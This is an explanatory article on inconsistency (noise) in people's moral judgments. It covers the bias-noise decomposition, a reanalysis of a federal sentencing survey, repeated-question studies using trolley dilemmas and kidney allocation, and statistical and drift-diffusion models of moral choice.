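# Noise in human moral judgment, and the deliberative and heuristic parts of moral reasoning

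## What counts as noise in a moral judgment?

Noise in moral judgment is unwanted variation in the answers people give to the same moral question. For example, someone asked in March which of two patients should receive a kidney may give a different answer in April, even with the same facts. Psychologists study this variation alongside the older question of how much of a moral judgment comes from conscious reasoning and how much from shortcuts and gut reactions. Noise matters to philosophers because they test moral theories against people's judgments about particular cases, and a judgment that changes from week to week is poor evidence. More recently, computer scientists have begun to fit statistical models to people's moral choices, and they have to decide which variations a model should reproduce.

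Suppose Ana sits on a hospital committee that allocates donated kidneys. She has thought about how to choose between patients and holds a clear rule. The kidney goes to the patient who would gain more years of life from it, unless the two gains are within two years of each other, in which case it goes to whoever has waited longer. Over several weeks she sees the same pair of patients ten times, scattered among so many other pairs that she does not recognise it. Patient A would gain fifteen years and has waited two. Patient B would gain ten years and has waited six. Ana picks A nine times and B once, late on a Friday. When a colleague shows her the B answer, she says she must have mixed up the columns.

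A rule here is any policy that settles the answer from the features of the case. The nine answers that follow from Ana's rule are signal, the part of her judgments that reflects the values and rules she holds. (With real people, researchers dispute which part that is.) The Friday answer is noise. It has no direction, since the same sort of slip could have turned a B into an A with another pair of patients. Bias is error that leans one way. If Ana tended to favour whichever patient appeared on the left of the screen, an observer could predict her errors, and averaging her repeated answers would not remove them. The Conversation's *Daniel Kahneman on noise* gives a similar example from fingerprint analysis. An analyst who declares a print a match one week and inconclusive another, with only the print to go on, is noisy, but one who changes the verdict after hearing that ballistics evidence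 points elsewhere is biased.

Small amounts of noise look bigger when a study asks each question only twice. If Ana slips independently one time in ten, two of her answers to this pair will conflict 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1).

Ana's rule is also a heuristic, a simple strategy that ignores some of the available information. The patients' files list how many dependents each has and whether either has a criminal record, but she never looks at those details. The rule is not noise, even if it is a bad way to allocate kidneys, because it gives the same answer for the same two patients every time. Someone who objects to the rule is objecting to Ana's values, or perhaps to a bias, and better concentration on Friday evenings would not fix either.

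Deliberation, the conscious and effortful weighing of reasons before a judgment, can be noisier than a heuristic. Ben, on the same committee, reads every line of both files and thinks for twenty minutes. On Monday he remembers a cousin who raised two children while on dialysis, and he gives dependents a lot of weight. By Thursday the long wait seems most important to him. He ends up choosing A six times and B four times. Ben took no shortcut and could defend each answer, yet he is much less consistent than Ana. Some of this variation might be a real change of mind, in which case his new view would last. If his answers go back and forth depending on what he happens to recall, the variation is noise.

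An intuition is a judgment that comes to mind without conscious reasoning, and it can also be steady or unsteady. Someone who recoils every time at the thought of pushing a stranger off a bridge has an intuition with hardly any noise. How a judgment arises is therefore separate from how consistently a person repeats it. A heuristic doesn't have to be intuitive either. Ana worked hers out deliberately, and other people may use the same one without noticing.

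### The trolley cases and the kidney comparison

Much of the evidence on these matters comes from two kinds of question. The trolley cases go back to the philosophers Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the switch case, a bystander can turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. In the footbridge case, the only way to stop it is to push a large man off a bridge into its path, which will kill him. Both cases trade one life for five, but people accept the trade much more readily in the switch case. *Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) describes an experiment in which fewer than one person in ten would ordinarily push the man.

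In psychology, a sacrificial dilemma is a case in which harming one person would save several others. Psychologists call accepting the sacrifice "utilitarian", after the theory that ranks acts by their total consequences for everyone, and refusing it "deontological", after theories on which some acts are wrong even when they would do more good. The labels describe only the answer, since a person can refuse the sacrifice without holding any moral theory.

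The trolley cases also show why whether an effect counts as bias or noise depends partly on how researchers collect the answers. *The (un)reliability of moral judgments*, a survey of experiments, covers studies in which the verdict on one case depends on whether the other case came first. If every participant sees the footbridge before the switch, the order shifts verdicts in one direction and counts as bias, but if a computer shuffles the order at each session, the same effect appears as scatter in one person's answers. Similarly, a cheerful mood may push a judgment in a fairly predictable direction, but because moods change, Kahneman and colleagues class their effect as occasion noise, the variation between one person's judgments of the same case at different times.

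The kidney comparison asks which of two patients should get an available kidney. In the version that Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, put to twenty members of the US public, six features describe each patient:

- the years of life the patient can expect to gain from the transplant
- the number of dependents
- the level of obesity
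- weekly work hours after the transplant
- years on the waiting list
- the number of past serious crimes

A typical dilemma asks for a choice between a patient with three dependents who has spent one year on the list and a patient with no dependents who has spent seven years on it, with everything else equal. A question that asks for a choice between two described options is called a pairwise comparison.

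The kidney comparison is more practical than the footbridge for studying noise because its six numbers are easier to forget. Kahneman and colleagues point out that someone who recognises a case tends to repeat their earlier answer, to save effort and stay consistent, which hides occasion noise. An experimenter can show the same kidney comparison twice with less risk of this. The experimenter can also change one feature at a time to work out what rule a person is following. However, the kidney comparison is less vivid than the footbridge, and may lack some of the emotion that real moral decisions carry.

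### Bias, noise and the right answer

The authors of *Noise* are a psychologist, a professor of strategy and a legal scholar, and their subject is professional judgment in general. They begin with quantities that have a true value, such as next year's sales. Every judgment then has an error, and one can write each error as the average error (the bias) plus a remainder that differs from judgment to judgment. Square this sum and average it over all the judgments. The remainders average zero by construction, so the cross term disappears, and what is left is

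mean squared error = bias² + noise²

where noise is the standard deviation of the judgments, roughly their typical distance from their own average.

In the book's example, forecasters at an invented company estimate its market share at 44% on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and the true figure is 34%. Bias and noise are both 10, so the mean squared error is 200 (10² + 10²). Halving either one reduces it to 125. On this measure, reducing noise helps as much as reducing bias by the same amount, which is the book's main reason for taking noise seriously.

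The equation does not carry over to ethics as it stands. Kahneman and colleagues restrict it to predictions and estimates. The idea of a true value is much harder to apply to evaluative judgments, and nobody can compute the mean squared error of a verdict on the footbridge case. Even if we could specify the errors, they would rarely be equally serious in both directions, or grow more serious with the square of their size.

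The noise term can still be measured, however. *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an excerpt from Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's book, illustrates this with a shooting target. Someone looking at the back of the target, where the bull's-eye is invisible, can see at once whether the holes are tightly clustered or widely scattered, but cannot tell whether a tight cluster is on the mark or well to the left of it. The position of the bull's-eye is needed to measure bias but not scatter.

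People disagree about which moral judgments are correct. Utilitarians and their critics have not agreed on the footbridge case, and some philosophers doubt that there is a correct answer. A researcher can still ask one person the same question ten times and count how often the answer changes. If people were found to contradict themselves on a fifth of such questions, that finding would hold whichever moral theory is true, unlike most other findings about the quality of moral judgment.

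This finding is limited, though, because a person can be consistent and still be wrong. A committee member who turned down every patient of a certain religion would show no noise. Repetition can also show that some of a person's answers are out of line with others, but not which of them are wrong. In Ana's case, the stated rule settles which are wrong. Without the rule, the nine-to-one split would only suggest that the one different answer was wrong, since she might have read the file properly on just that evening.

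Researchers can detect some biases without knowing the right answer. If Ana agrees that a patient's position on the screen should make no difference, a researcher can swap the two patients and see whether her choice changes. If she tends to choose the patient on the left, she is biased by her own standards, whatever the right way to allocate kidneys may be. *The (un)reliability of moral judgments* similarly defines unreliability as sensitivity to factors that people would, on reflection, consider morally irrelevant. This method works only where people agree about what is irrelevant. They agree that screen position is irrelevant, but they agree much less about whether a patient's criminal record should count.

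### The sentencing study

When many people judge many cases, the noise itself divides. Kahneman and colleagues use the name system noise for all the unwanted variation between people judging the same case, and split it into two parts:

system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

Level noise is variation in people's overall averages, as when one judge is harsher on average than another. Pattern noise is the variation that remains after allowing for those averages. In the book's example, a case draws an average sentence of 3.7 years, and one judge is 2 years more lenient than average overall, so the expected sentence from that judge is 1.7 years. The judge instead gives 4 years, and the extra 2.3 years is a pattern error, a sign that something about this case strikes this judge as especially bad. Pattern noise has a stable part, which would recur if the judge saw the case again, and a temporary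 part, called occasion noise.

The book's worked example is a survey of US federal judges. Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues (1981), in *Sentence Decisionmaking*, reported on interviews with 264 judges in the autumn of 1979 and analysed the sentences given by 208 of them. Each judge read sixteen invented cases of bank robbery or fraud. Seven facts described each case, including the offender's age and criminal record and the sum of money involved. The judges could impose any combination of prison, supervised time and a fine. The average prison term was seven years.

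To split the variation in prison terms, one starts from the sums of squares that Clancy and colleagues published, which are totals of squared deviations from an average. Differences between the cases contributed 49,735, differences in the judges' overall severity 23,916, and interactions 37,985. Dividing each by the 3,328 sentences (208 judges times 16 cases) gives variances of about 14.9, 7.2 and 11.4. The first reflects real differences between the crimes. The square roots of the second and third are level noise and pattern noise, in years. They come out larger than the figures in the book:

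| Years of prison | Kahneman and colleagues | Recalculated from Clancy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Level noise | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| Pattern noise | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| System noise | 3.4 | 4.3 |
| Average gap between two judges on one case | 3.8 | 4.9 |

The gap between the columns comes from an adjustment in the book's endnotes. Kahneman and colleagues moved 11% of the total variance from the interactions to the cases, because facts about a case can interact with one another and such effects belong to the case. That reasoning is sound, but the original analysis seems to have counted those effects there already. Sixteen cases can differ from one another in fifteen independent ways, and the row for cases in the 1981 table includes all fifteen, so the adjustment appears to count the same effects twice. The endnotes also give the variance of the sixteen average sentences as 15, which matches the unadjusted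 figure of 14.9. Without the adjustment, there was more noise than the book reports, which strengthens its general message. However, level and pattern noise were no longer about equal, as the book had claimed they were, because pattern noise made up roughly 60% of the noise variance.

Occasion noise, the instability of a single judge over time, is missing from both columns. Clancy and colleagues distinguished it from disagreement between judges, but measured only the disagreement. Each judge sentenced each case once, so the effects of passing influences can't be separated from the judge's stable tendencies. A bad mood that lasted through a ninety-minute interview would have raised all sixteen sentences and been counted as level noise. Kahneman and colleagues argue that occasion noise was probably small here, because experienced judges bring settled ideas to the task. There is some support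 for this in the data, since about two thirds of the interaction variance was associated with single features of the case, above all the type of offence. A judge who was unusually hard on one bank robber tended to be hard on the others. This looks more like a settled view than chance, though chance alone would produce some of that alignment. Still, only a second round of interviews could have measured occasion noise directly.

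The survey's figures are also a poor guide to real courts. Anderson, Kling and Stith compared judges with similar real caseloads and found that the average sentences of two typical judges differed by about 17%, or 4.9 months, in 1986–87. The corresponding gap in the survey was about three years, more than 40% of the average term. This comparison suggests that real courts have less level noise than the survey, although the two studies measured sentences differently and the comparison leaves out pattern noise. Kahneman and colleagues, however, suspect that courtrooms are noisier than the survey, since real cases give judges more to differ about. Clancy and colleagues themselves warned readers to treat their survey numbers as indicators of disagreement, not precise measures of disparity in real sentences.

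### When disagreement is not noise

Differences between judgments count as noise only if they are unwanted. Kahneman and colleagues apply the term to judges because a defendant's years in prison should not depend on which judge happens to be free that day, even if each judge has reasons for the sentence. They do not apply it to film critics who disagree about a film, because nobody wants critics to agree.

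Many of the judges' reasons were moral. Clancy and colleagues asked what each sentence was meant to achieve, such as deterring others, reforming the offender or keeping the offender off the streets. A majority of judges named the same goal in only three of the sixteen cases. In a subsample of 116 judges, about 40% of the variance in average prison terms was associated with the judges' general attitudes and the region where they worked. Judges who attached more importance to keeping offenders locked up gave longer terms, and self-described liberals gave shorter ones. This correlation does not prove that the judges' values caused the sentences, but it makes the variation hard to regard as random. The researchers concluded that the sentences were to a significant degree applications of each judge's political philosophy and core values.

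The same variation can be noise for one purpose and signal for another. A court system that wants equal treatment has reason to reduce level noise and pattern noise, whatever their source. Someone who wants to describe one judge's morality has reason to keep that variation, because the judge's usual severity and the kinds of crime the judge finds especially bad are what they are trying to describe. If another member of Ana's committee always puts dependents first, the two will keep disagreeing about many pairs of patients, even if neither is noisy. Averaging their answers would produce a rule that neither holds.

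Stable disagreement can come from errors about facts as well as differences in values. Two committee members who share every value may still disagree because one of them wrongly believes that transplants usually fail in obese patients. This error is a bias because it pushes judgments in one direction. Distinguishing such errors from differences in values requires asking people for their reasons as well as their answers. Occasion noise is simpler to detect, by asking the same person the same question more than once.

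Keswani and colleagues study whether computer models can capture people's judgments about kidney allocation. They propose that such a model should represent both the deliberative and the heuristic parts of a person's moral decision-making, but leave out idiosyncrasies such as noise in how the person applies well-considered rules. In Ana's case, the model would keep her rule about years and waiting time and drop her Friday answer.

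## How often do people give different answers to the same moral question?

When someone answers the same hard moral question at two different times, the answers conflict roughly 14 to 20% of the time. On easy questions, they almost never conflict. These figures come from a handful of studies. Most participants were taking paid online surveys about invented cases, so the figures may not hold for real decisions.

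### Sacrificial dilemmas a week apart

In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave 288 people, nearly all British, the same six sacrificial dilemmas twice, six to eight days apart. Participants rated whether the character should make the sacrifice, from 1 ("definitely should") to 7 ("definitely should not"), with 4 for "neither". The researchers changed the characters' names between sessions to make the stories harder to recognise.

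On average, 49% of participants changed their rating of a given dilemma, by about two points. For 14%, the new rating was on the other side of the midpoint, meaning they switched between saying that the character should act and saying that the character should not. These switches averaged 3.6 points on a scale six points wide, so many were more than small changes around the midpoint. About another 11% moved onto or off the midpoint.

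| Dilemma | The sacrifice | Changed rating | Switched sides | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas | Divert poison gas towards one worker | 56% | 20% | .55 |
| Shark | Draw a shark towards one swimmer | 55% | 16% | .62 |
| Expedition | Cut a fellow hostage's throat | 55% | 16% | .66 |
| Baby | Smother a crying baby to hide from soldiers | 51% | 12% | .74 |
| Footbridge | Push a man in front of a railroad car | 48% | 10% | .72 |
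| Transplant | Kill a patient for their organs | 30% | 8% | .61 |

The last column is the correlation between the first and second ratings. It is high when people keep their positions relative to one another, and near zero when the first ratings don't predict the second. The correlation can be low even when few people switch sides. The transplant case had the fewest switches but the second-lowest correlation, probably because almost everyone rejects killing the patient. When people's first ratings are so similar, a few large changes can greatly lower the correlation.

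The switches were spread across many participants. If everyone had the same 14% chance of switching on every dilemma, about 40% of participants would never switch, 40% would switch once, 16% twice and 4% more often. The actual figures were 46%, 33%, 16% and 5%. In a third session a week later, the switching rate was slightly lower, at 12%, among the 241 participants whose answers the researchers analysed.

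Whether 14% is a lot depends on how the answers are used. Some psychologists have used a single dilemma to classify people as utilitarian or deontological, and Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that about one person in seven would get a different label a week later. In *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (2020), a master's thesis on the same data, Rehren concludes more broadly that 10 to 20% of moral judgments of the kinds it covers are unreliable. The philosopher Demaree-Cotton had suggested that being wrong 20% of the time might be acceptable. Rehren disagrees, because moral mistakes can lead to bad laws and even war.

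If a dilemma has a right answer, one of two opposite answers to it must be wrong. A 14% rate of conflict therefore means that at least 7% of the answers are wrong. The true error rate could be much higher, because people can also give the same wrong answer twice.

### Averaged scores

Helzer, Fleeson and colleagues (2017) had earlier reached a more reassuring conclusion. In *Once a Utilitarian, Consistently a Utilitarian?*, they surveyed 122 adults twice, at least eight days apart, and asked for yes-or-no verdicts on five sacrificial dilemmas. They averaged each person's answers into a single score, and the scores from the two sessions correlated at .66. Based on this result and two further experiments on the effects of context, they described people's moral judgments as "robustly consistent", at least in how utilitarian they are.

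Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong also found an overall correlation of .66, and regard their result as a replication. However, they calculated a correlation for each of the six dilemmas and then averaged them, whereas Helzer and colleagues averaged each person's answers before calculating a correlation. Averaging answers hides switches that cancel out. Suppose someone accepts the sacrifice in four dilemmas out of five, and a week later again accepts four but refuses a different one. Their score is 80% both times, although two of their five answers have changed. If everyone's score stayed the same in this way, the correlation between sessions would be 1. Since averaging tends to raise correlations, the answers to individual dilemmas in the earlier study probably had a correlation below .66.

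Combining a person's answers to many dilemmas into one score doesn't always make that score stable. *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* cites correlations between sessions above .80 for two such scores, but only .41 for a third, which measures a general preference for doing nothing.

### Are dilemmas a special case?

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found little sign that people waver more on sacrificial dilemmas than on other moral questions, even though these dilemmas set strong moral concerns against each other. Their correlation of .66 was well within the range that other researchers had reported for questionnaires and interviews about morality. That range ran from .44 to .87 once Rehren's thesis added another questionnaire.

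Rehren also counted switches on the moral foundations questionnaire, which measures how much people care about harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. In other researchers' published data, 127 people rated the questionnaire's moral statements three times. Depending on the topic, 13 to 20% of them switched between agreeing and disagreeing over the first two and a half years, and 10 to 15% over the following year. Rehren concluded that the switch rates for the dilemmas, 14% and 12%, were not unusual.

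This comparison probably makes answers to the dilemmas look more stable than they are. People had a week to change their minds about the dilemmas, but years to change them about the statements. The questionnaire's standard six-point scale also has no midpoint, so moving one step from slight agreement to slight disagreement counts as a switch. Switching sides on a dilemma takes at least two steps. People may well be steadier about general moral statements than about dilemmas.

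Luttrell and Togans (2020) note in *The Stability of Moralized Attitudes Over Time* that when people see a moral basis for an attitude, it tends to survive a direct challenge. But people who resist a challenge may still give different answers to the same question on two ordinary days.

### Kidney comparisons over ten sessions

With only two answers per question, a researcher can't tell someone who slipped once from someone who was guessing. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) collected many more for *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asking participants to judge 60 kidney comparisons in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the comparisons came up in every session, three with an obvious answer and three that the researchers expected to be hard. Study One described each patient by four features and showed each repeated comparison once a session. Study Two used five features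 and showed each repeated comparison twice a session, so each person could answer it up to twenty times. The researchers also swapped the patients' positions and shuffled the order of the features to make the repeated comparisons harder to recognise.

In one easy comparison, both patients would gain ten years of life and neither has dependents. One has waited seven years and is of normal weight, while the other has waited one year and is morbidly obese. In one hard comparison, Patient A would gain ten years, has one elderly dependent and has waited five years. Patient B would gain twenty years, has no dependents and has waited three years. They also differ in weight and in how much they could work.

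Boerstler and colleagues measured consistency by response stability, the share of a person's answers to a repeated question that match their most common answer. Someone who chooses Patient A eight times out of ten is 80% stable. Average stability was about 99% on the easy comparisons in both studies, and 86%, 86% and 88% on the three hard comparisons in Study Two. Only one of the supposedly hard comparisons in Study One really divided people, with 90% stability.

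Participants varied widely around these averages. On each hard comparison in Study Two, 15 to 23 participants gave the same answer every time, while three or four had stability below 60%. Only five of the 52 participants were perfectly stable on all six repeated comparisons.

Much of the disagreement between participants reflected stable differences between them rather than this kind of noise. In the hard comparison described above, 53% of answers favoured Patient A and 47% favoured Patient B, but individuals gave their own usual answer 86% of the time. A researcher who asked each person only once would see a nearly even split and could not tell whether the participants held opposing views or were all guessing.

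Misclicks probably explain few of the changes. In Study Two, participants could go back and change each choice when they saw a confirmation window, but they did so less than 2% of the time, even on the hard comparisons. However, some people may have confirmed without looking.

The main weakness of the research is its small samples. Boerstler and colleagues recruited 30 people for Study One and 82 for Study Two, but only 17 and 29 gave all 600 answers. The researchers analysed everyone who gave at least 300, which left 19 and 52 people. With 52 people who vary this much, the average for a hard comparison is uncertain by about four percentage points either way. The results may also understate how inconsistent people generally are, because people who can judge hundreds of kidney patients without losing interest may be more consistent than people who give up.

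### What 86% stability means

A stability of 86% is less impressive than it may seem, because the lowest possible score is 50%. Someone who tossed a coin for every answer would usually score higher than that, since one side tends to come up more often by chance. On average, the more frequent side accounts for 75% of the results over two tosses, about 62% over ten and about 59% over twenty. A score of 86% over twenty answers is therefore about two thirds of the way from guessing to perfect consistency.

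An alternative is to count how often two single answers agree. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), a paper on the human ratings that companies use to train AI models, proposes a measure of this kind. Someone who answered by coin toss would score about 50%, and raters who score near that level probably have no real opinion on the question, according to the paper.

To convert response stability into this measure, suppose someone picks their usual answer with probability p, independently each time. Two of their answers then conflict with probability 2p(1−p), the same calculation as for Ana's slips. At 86% stability, they conflict about 24% of the time.

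The figure is lower when some people are more stable than others. If half the group always gives the same answer and the other half picks its usual answer 72% of the time, average stability is still 86%. But two answers from the same person never conflict in the first half and conflict about 40% of the time in the second, which averages out at 20%. The participants in Study Two varied by about this much, so two answers from the same person to a hard kidney comparison conflicted roughly one time in five. The rate was one in seven for the sacrificial dilemmas, where people could also answer "neither".

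### Rushed answers, long lists and close calls

Rushing does not seem to explain why people contradicted themselves in Boerstler and colleagues' studies. In Study Two, average stability was 93% for all the repeated comparisons and 92% for answers that took nine seconds or longer. On each hard comparison, answers that went against a person's usual choice took longer, with a median of eight seconds instead of six.

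The number of differences between the patients didn't seem to matter much either, although six comparisons were too few for a strong test. The patients differed on all five features in all three hard comparisons and in one of the easy ones, yet people's answers to that easy one were 99% stable. Four of its five features favoured the same patient, whereas the features in the hard comparisons were more evenly divided.

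The best predictor of whether people gave stable answers was how close the choice was for them. The researchers estimated how much weight each participant gave to each feature and used these weights to score the two patients. On the hard comparisons, participants' answers were more stable when their scores for the two patients were further apart, with a correlation of .43.

Part of this correlation may be circular. The weights came from all of a person's answers, including those to the repeated comparisons, so someone who kept changing their mind about two patients would tend to end up with similar scores for them. But in a study of 404 people, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) estimated the weights only from non-repeated comparisons and again found that answers were less stable when the choice was closer.

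### Comparing models from different sessions

Six repeated comparisons are a small sample of what a person might be asked, so Boerstler and colleagues also used the other answers. They fitted a statistical model to each person's answers from each session and used it to predict a choice for every possible pair of patients. They measured model stability by counting how often models from two sessions of the same person agreed. They also compared models of different people, and models of a simulated person who followed a fixed rule without error. In Study Two, the simulated person always chose the patient who had waited longer, and used the other features only to break ties.

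| Average agreement between models | Study One | Study Two |
|---|---|---|
| Same person, different sessions | 81% | 80% |
| Different people | 75% | 73% |
| Simulated rule-follower, different sessions | 88% | 89% |

The simulated person was completely consistent, so the missing 11 or 12 points in the bottom row must come from the method. Sixty answers are too few to determine a rule exactly, and each session used a largely different set of comparisons. Real people therefore fell 7 to 9 points short of the practical maximum, rather than 20.

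Boerstler and colleagues conclude that participants changed how they made decisions between sessions. That is possible, but the two fitted models would also differ if a person kept the same rule and made random errors, misapplying it in a few of the 60 comparisons one day and in different ones the next.

The researchers were also surprised that people agreed with themselves only slightly more than with others. But they modeled each person from all of that person's sessions, usually several hundred answers, when comparing different people, and from only about 60 answers per session when comparing one person's sessions. Models based on so few answers contain more random error, which lowers their agreement, so the real difference between self-agreement and agreement with others is probably larger than the table shows.

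### Changes within twenty minutes

Over two weeks, people can reconsider their answers or hear a new argument. Surdina and Sanborn (2017), in *Temporal variability in moral value judgement*, left little time for either by repeating the moral foundations questionnaire six times in one session of 20 to 25 minutes. They recruited 80 psychology students and excluded 14 who failed attention checks. Students answered with a slider because its exact position is harder to remember than a number.

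Some variation was inevitable, since people can't put a slider in exactly the same place every time. Surdina and Sanborn wanted to know whether this imprecision explained all of it. They subtracted each student's average answer to each question, leaving only the changes between rounds, and excluded the first round, when the questions were still new. If students had just drifted towards one end of the slider, their answers on every topic should have moved together.

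The data fitted best with at least two separate sources of randomness, one affecting harm and fairness and the other affecting loyalty, authority and purity. In a given round, a student might rate both cruelty and unfairness as slightly more important than usual, without a matching change in their rating of respect for authority. Surdina and Sanborn take this as evidence that people's moral values themselves vary from moment to moment.

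The movements were small, though, and the way students used the slider might still explain the pattern. Average answers were above 70 out of 100 for harm and fairness, but between 42 and 51 for the other three topics. A student who became more reluctant to use the high end of the scale would lower their harm and fairness ratings together but barely change the others, even if their values stayed the same.

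## Is the inconsistency random, or does it follow a pattern?

It may be possible to predict which questions Ben will answer inconsistently, even though nobody can predict which of his ten answers will favour Patient B. If noise enters while a person weighs one patient against another, contradictions should be common when the patients are closely matched and rare otherwise. If it enters later, when the person applies a rule, contradictions may be as common on easy questions as on hard ones. Psychologists have models of both kinds, some of which also predict how long people take to answer or how large their errors are.

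### Noise in weighing and noise in applying a rule

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that the strength of a person's response to a thing varies from moment to moment around an average, following a bell curve. Someone comparing two things picks whichever seems stronger at that moment, so the choice often changes when the averages are close. Thurstone applied this idea to morality in the same year, by asking students which of two crimes was more serious. The Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, makes almost the same predictions with a simpler formula. If one option scores d points more than the other, the probability of choosing it is

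p = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

The size of d depends on the noise as well as the options. If a person's judgments became twice as noisy, d would halve on every question.

Suppose Ben gives a patient 0.4 points for each year of life gained and 0.4 for each year on the waiting list. Patient A, who would gain fifteen years and has waited two, scores 6.8. Patient B, who would gain ten and has waited six, scores 6.4. The difference is 0.4, so Ben should choose A about 60% of the time, which fits the six times out of ten that he chose A.

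A lapse model instead assumes that the person has a definite rule but answers at random in a fixed share of cases, however clear the case is. Half of the random answers will match the rule anyway, so someone who lapses 24% of the time gives the answer that fits their rule 88% of the time. The table compares the two models and a third that combines them.

| How A compares with B | d | Chooses A: noise in weighing | Chooses A: 24% lapses | Chooses A: noise in weighing and 2% lapses |
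|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gains 5 more years, has waited 4 fewer | 0.4 | 60% | 88% | 60% |
| Gains 5 more years, same wait | 2 | 88% | 88% | 87% |
| Gains 10 more years, same wait | 4 | 98% | 88% | 97% |
| Gains 25 more years, same wait | 10 | over 99.9% | 88% | 99% |

The easy cases at the bottom of the table can distinguish the models, unlike the second row, where their predictions are nearly the same. If the only noise is in weighing, contradictions almost disappear as the gap grows, but with lapses they never fall below a fixed rate. Responses to the easy kidney comparisons were about 99% stable, so pure lapses can account for only about 2% of answers.

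The rest of the noise need not come from weighing. Ana doesn't weigh anything, but she could still make most of her mistakes on close cases. Suppose two patients would gain fifteen and twelve years. Under her rule the first should get the kidney, because the gap is more than two years. If she misreads twelve as thirteen, the gap shrinks to two and she gives the kidney to whoever has waited longer. A one-year misreading would make no difference if the gains were fifteen and five. Mistakes caused by misreading the facts therefore cluster around a rule's cutoff, much as mistakes in weighing cluster around ties.

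### Do the preferences themselves change?

Someone who chooses inconsistently may have one fixed ranking of the options and sometimes fail to express it, or their ranking may change from one occasion to another. These two possibilities can produce different patterns of choice. Suppose someone chooses patient A over B on 90% of occasions, and B over C on 90%. If their ranking changes but is complete on each occasion, it must put A above B and B above C at least 80% of the time, so they must choose A over C at least that often. If their ranking is fixed but their error rate differs between pairs, they could choose A over C just 55% of the time.

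*(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment* tests such models on the moral choices of 28 people. In all of the models, preferences are transitive, so anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Everyone's choices were compatible with a fixed ranking if the model allowed a lot of error, but a version that allowed only small error rates performed poorly. Everyone's choices were also compatible with changing rankings, and a statistical comparison favoured this model overall.

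This result suggests that much of the noise was in people's preferences rather than in how they reported them. Ben, whose priorities shift from day to day, would fit this description. But 28 people are a small sample, and both models could account for all of them, which shows how hard the models are to tell apart.

### Why close calls take longer

Drift-diffusion models describe a choice as a gradual build-up of evidence, so they predict both what a person chooses and how long the choice takes. In a simplified version, a marker starts halfway between two boundaries, one for each patient and each five steps away. At each moment, the person notices or recalls a piece of evidence, and the marker moves one step towards the patient that evidence favours. Some steps go the wrong way because the evidence is noisy. When the marker reaches a boundary, the person chooses that patient. The drift is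 the marker's average speed towards one boundary. The predicted time also includes some time for reading the question and pressing a key. In the full model, the marker moves continuously.

Let q be the chance that a step goes towards the higher-scoring patient. The chance of choosing that patient then follows the Bradley-Terry formula, with d = 5 × ln(q / (1 − q)). Three values of q reproduce the earlier percentages and add a prediction about time:

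| Chance that a step goes the right way (q) | d | Chooses the higher-scoring patient | Average number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 0.4 | 60% | 25 |
| 60% | 2 | 88% | 19 |
| 69% | 4 | 98% | 13 |

Close calls are slower and less consistent. But a decision can also be slow because the person is cautious and waits for more evidence, which makes their choices more consistent. In the model, a more cautious person has boundaries that are further away. With boundaries ten steps away and a q of 60%, the person chooses the higher-scoring patient 98% of the time instead of 88%, but takes 48 steps on average.

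The simple model also predicts that a person who answers the same question repeatedly will take as long, on average, to give an unusual answer as a usual one. In the kidney studies, the unusual answers took longer. Perhaps the strength of the evidence varied between sessions, and people were slower and less predictable when it was weak. Or perhaps the people who saw the two options as most nearly equal were slower in general and also gave most of the unusual answers.

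The marker can start closer to one boundary than the other. Suppose the boundaries stand for acting and doing nothing in a sacrificial dilemma, and the evidence is evenly balanced. If the marker starts two steps from the middle, on the "do nothing" side, the person will do nothing 70% of the time. This tendency to do nothing is a bias, while the randomness of the steps is noise.

### Tests on moral choices

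Cohen and Ahn applied a model of this type to sacrificial dilemmas in 2016. Cohen and Quinlan describe how it works in *Why moral judgments change across variations of trolley-like problems*. In earlier research, American students had rated how much they valued various people and things, compared with a chimpanzee worth 1,000 points. The ratings for each person or thing, such as a nun, form a distribution. At each step, the model draws a random value from each option's distribution, and the marker moves towards the option with the higher value. The more the two distributions overlap, the slower and less predictable the choice should be.

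In Cohen and Quinlan's first experiment, students decided whether to save one person by causing another to be killed. The people came from a list of 23 types, such as a thief, a judge and an astronaut. Among the 74 students analysed, those choosing between people with greater overlap responded more slowly and saved the higher-valued person less often. The overlap accounted for 97% of the variation in average choices and 88% of the variation in average response times. Students also leaned towards doing nothing, acting only 38% of the time although the higher-valued person was in danger in about half the trials. In a second experiment, in which the person in danger would be tortured to death, they acted 44% of the time.

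The same American ratings predicted the choices of British and Chinese students. Cohen, Quinlan and Liu (2023) report in *Moral judgments are value-based decisions driven by culturally stable valuations* that the model accounted for 88 to 93% of the variation in these students' averaged choices and response times. The Chinese students leaned much more strongly towards doing nothing. In the model, their starting point was 57% of the way from the middle to the boundary for doing nothing, compared with 10% or less for the British students.

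These percentages are high partly because they describe averages over many people and trials. They also don't show how consistent any individual was, because the models count a choice as an error when it goes against other students' average ratings. A student who always saved the thief rather than the astronaut would appear to make many errors, despite never changing their mind. The researchers assume that people share roughly the same values, so they cannot separate noise from stable disagreement.

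Zhu, Grueschow and colleagues (2026), in *Moral and perceptual conflict processing are implemented by distinct brain activation*, avoided this problem by comparing each person's choices with their own earlier ratings. Participants first rated the severity of the moral violation in each of a set of pictures, and later saw the pictures in pairs and chose the worse violation. When a participant's ratings of two pictures were closer, the choice was slower and less likely to match the ratings. In other trials, participants chose the picture that covered more of the background. The same drift-diffusion model fitted both kinds of choice, and people who waited for more evidence in one tended to do so in the other.

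This is better evidence that moral noise clusters at close calls, though some of the mismatches may come from noise in the original ratings. If a participant gave two pictures almost the same rating, a small random error could have put them in the wrong order. Difficult moral choices were also associated with activity in different brain regions from difficult choices about size, so the good fit doesn't mean the brain handles both kinds of choice in the same way.

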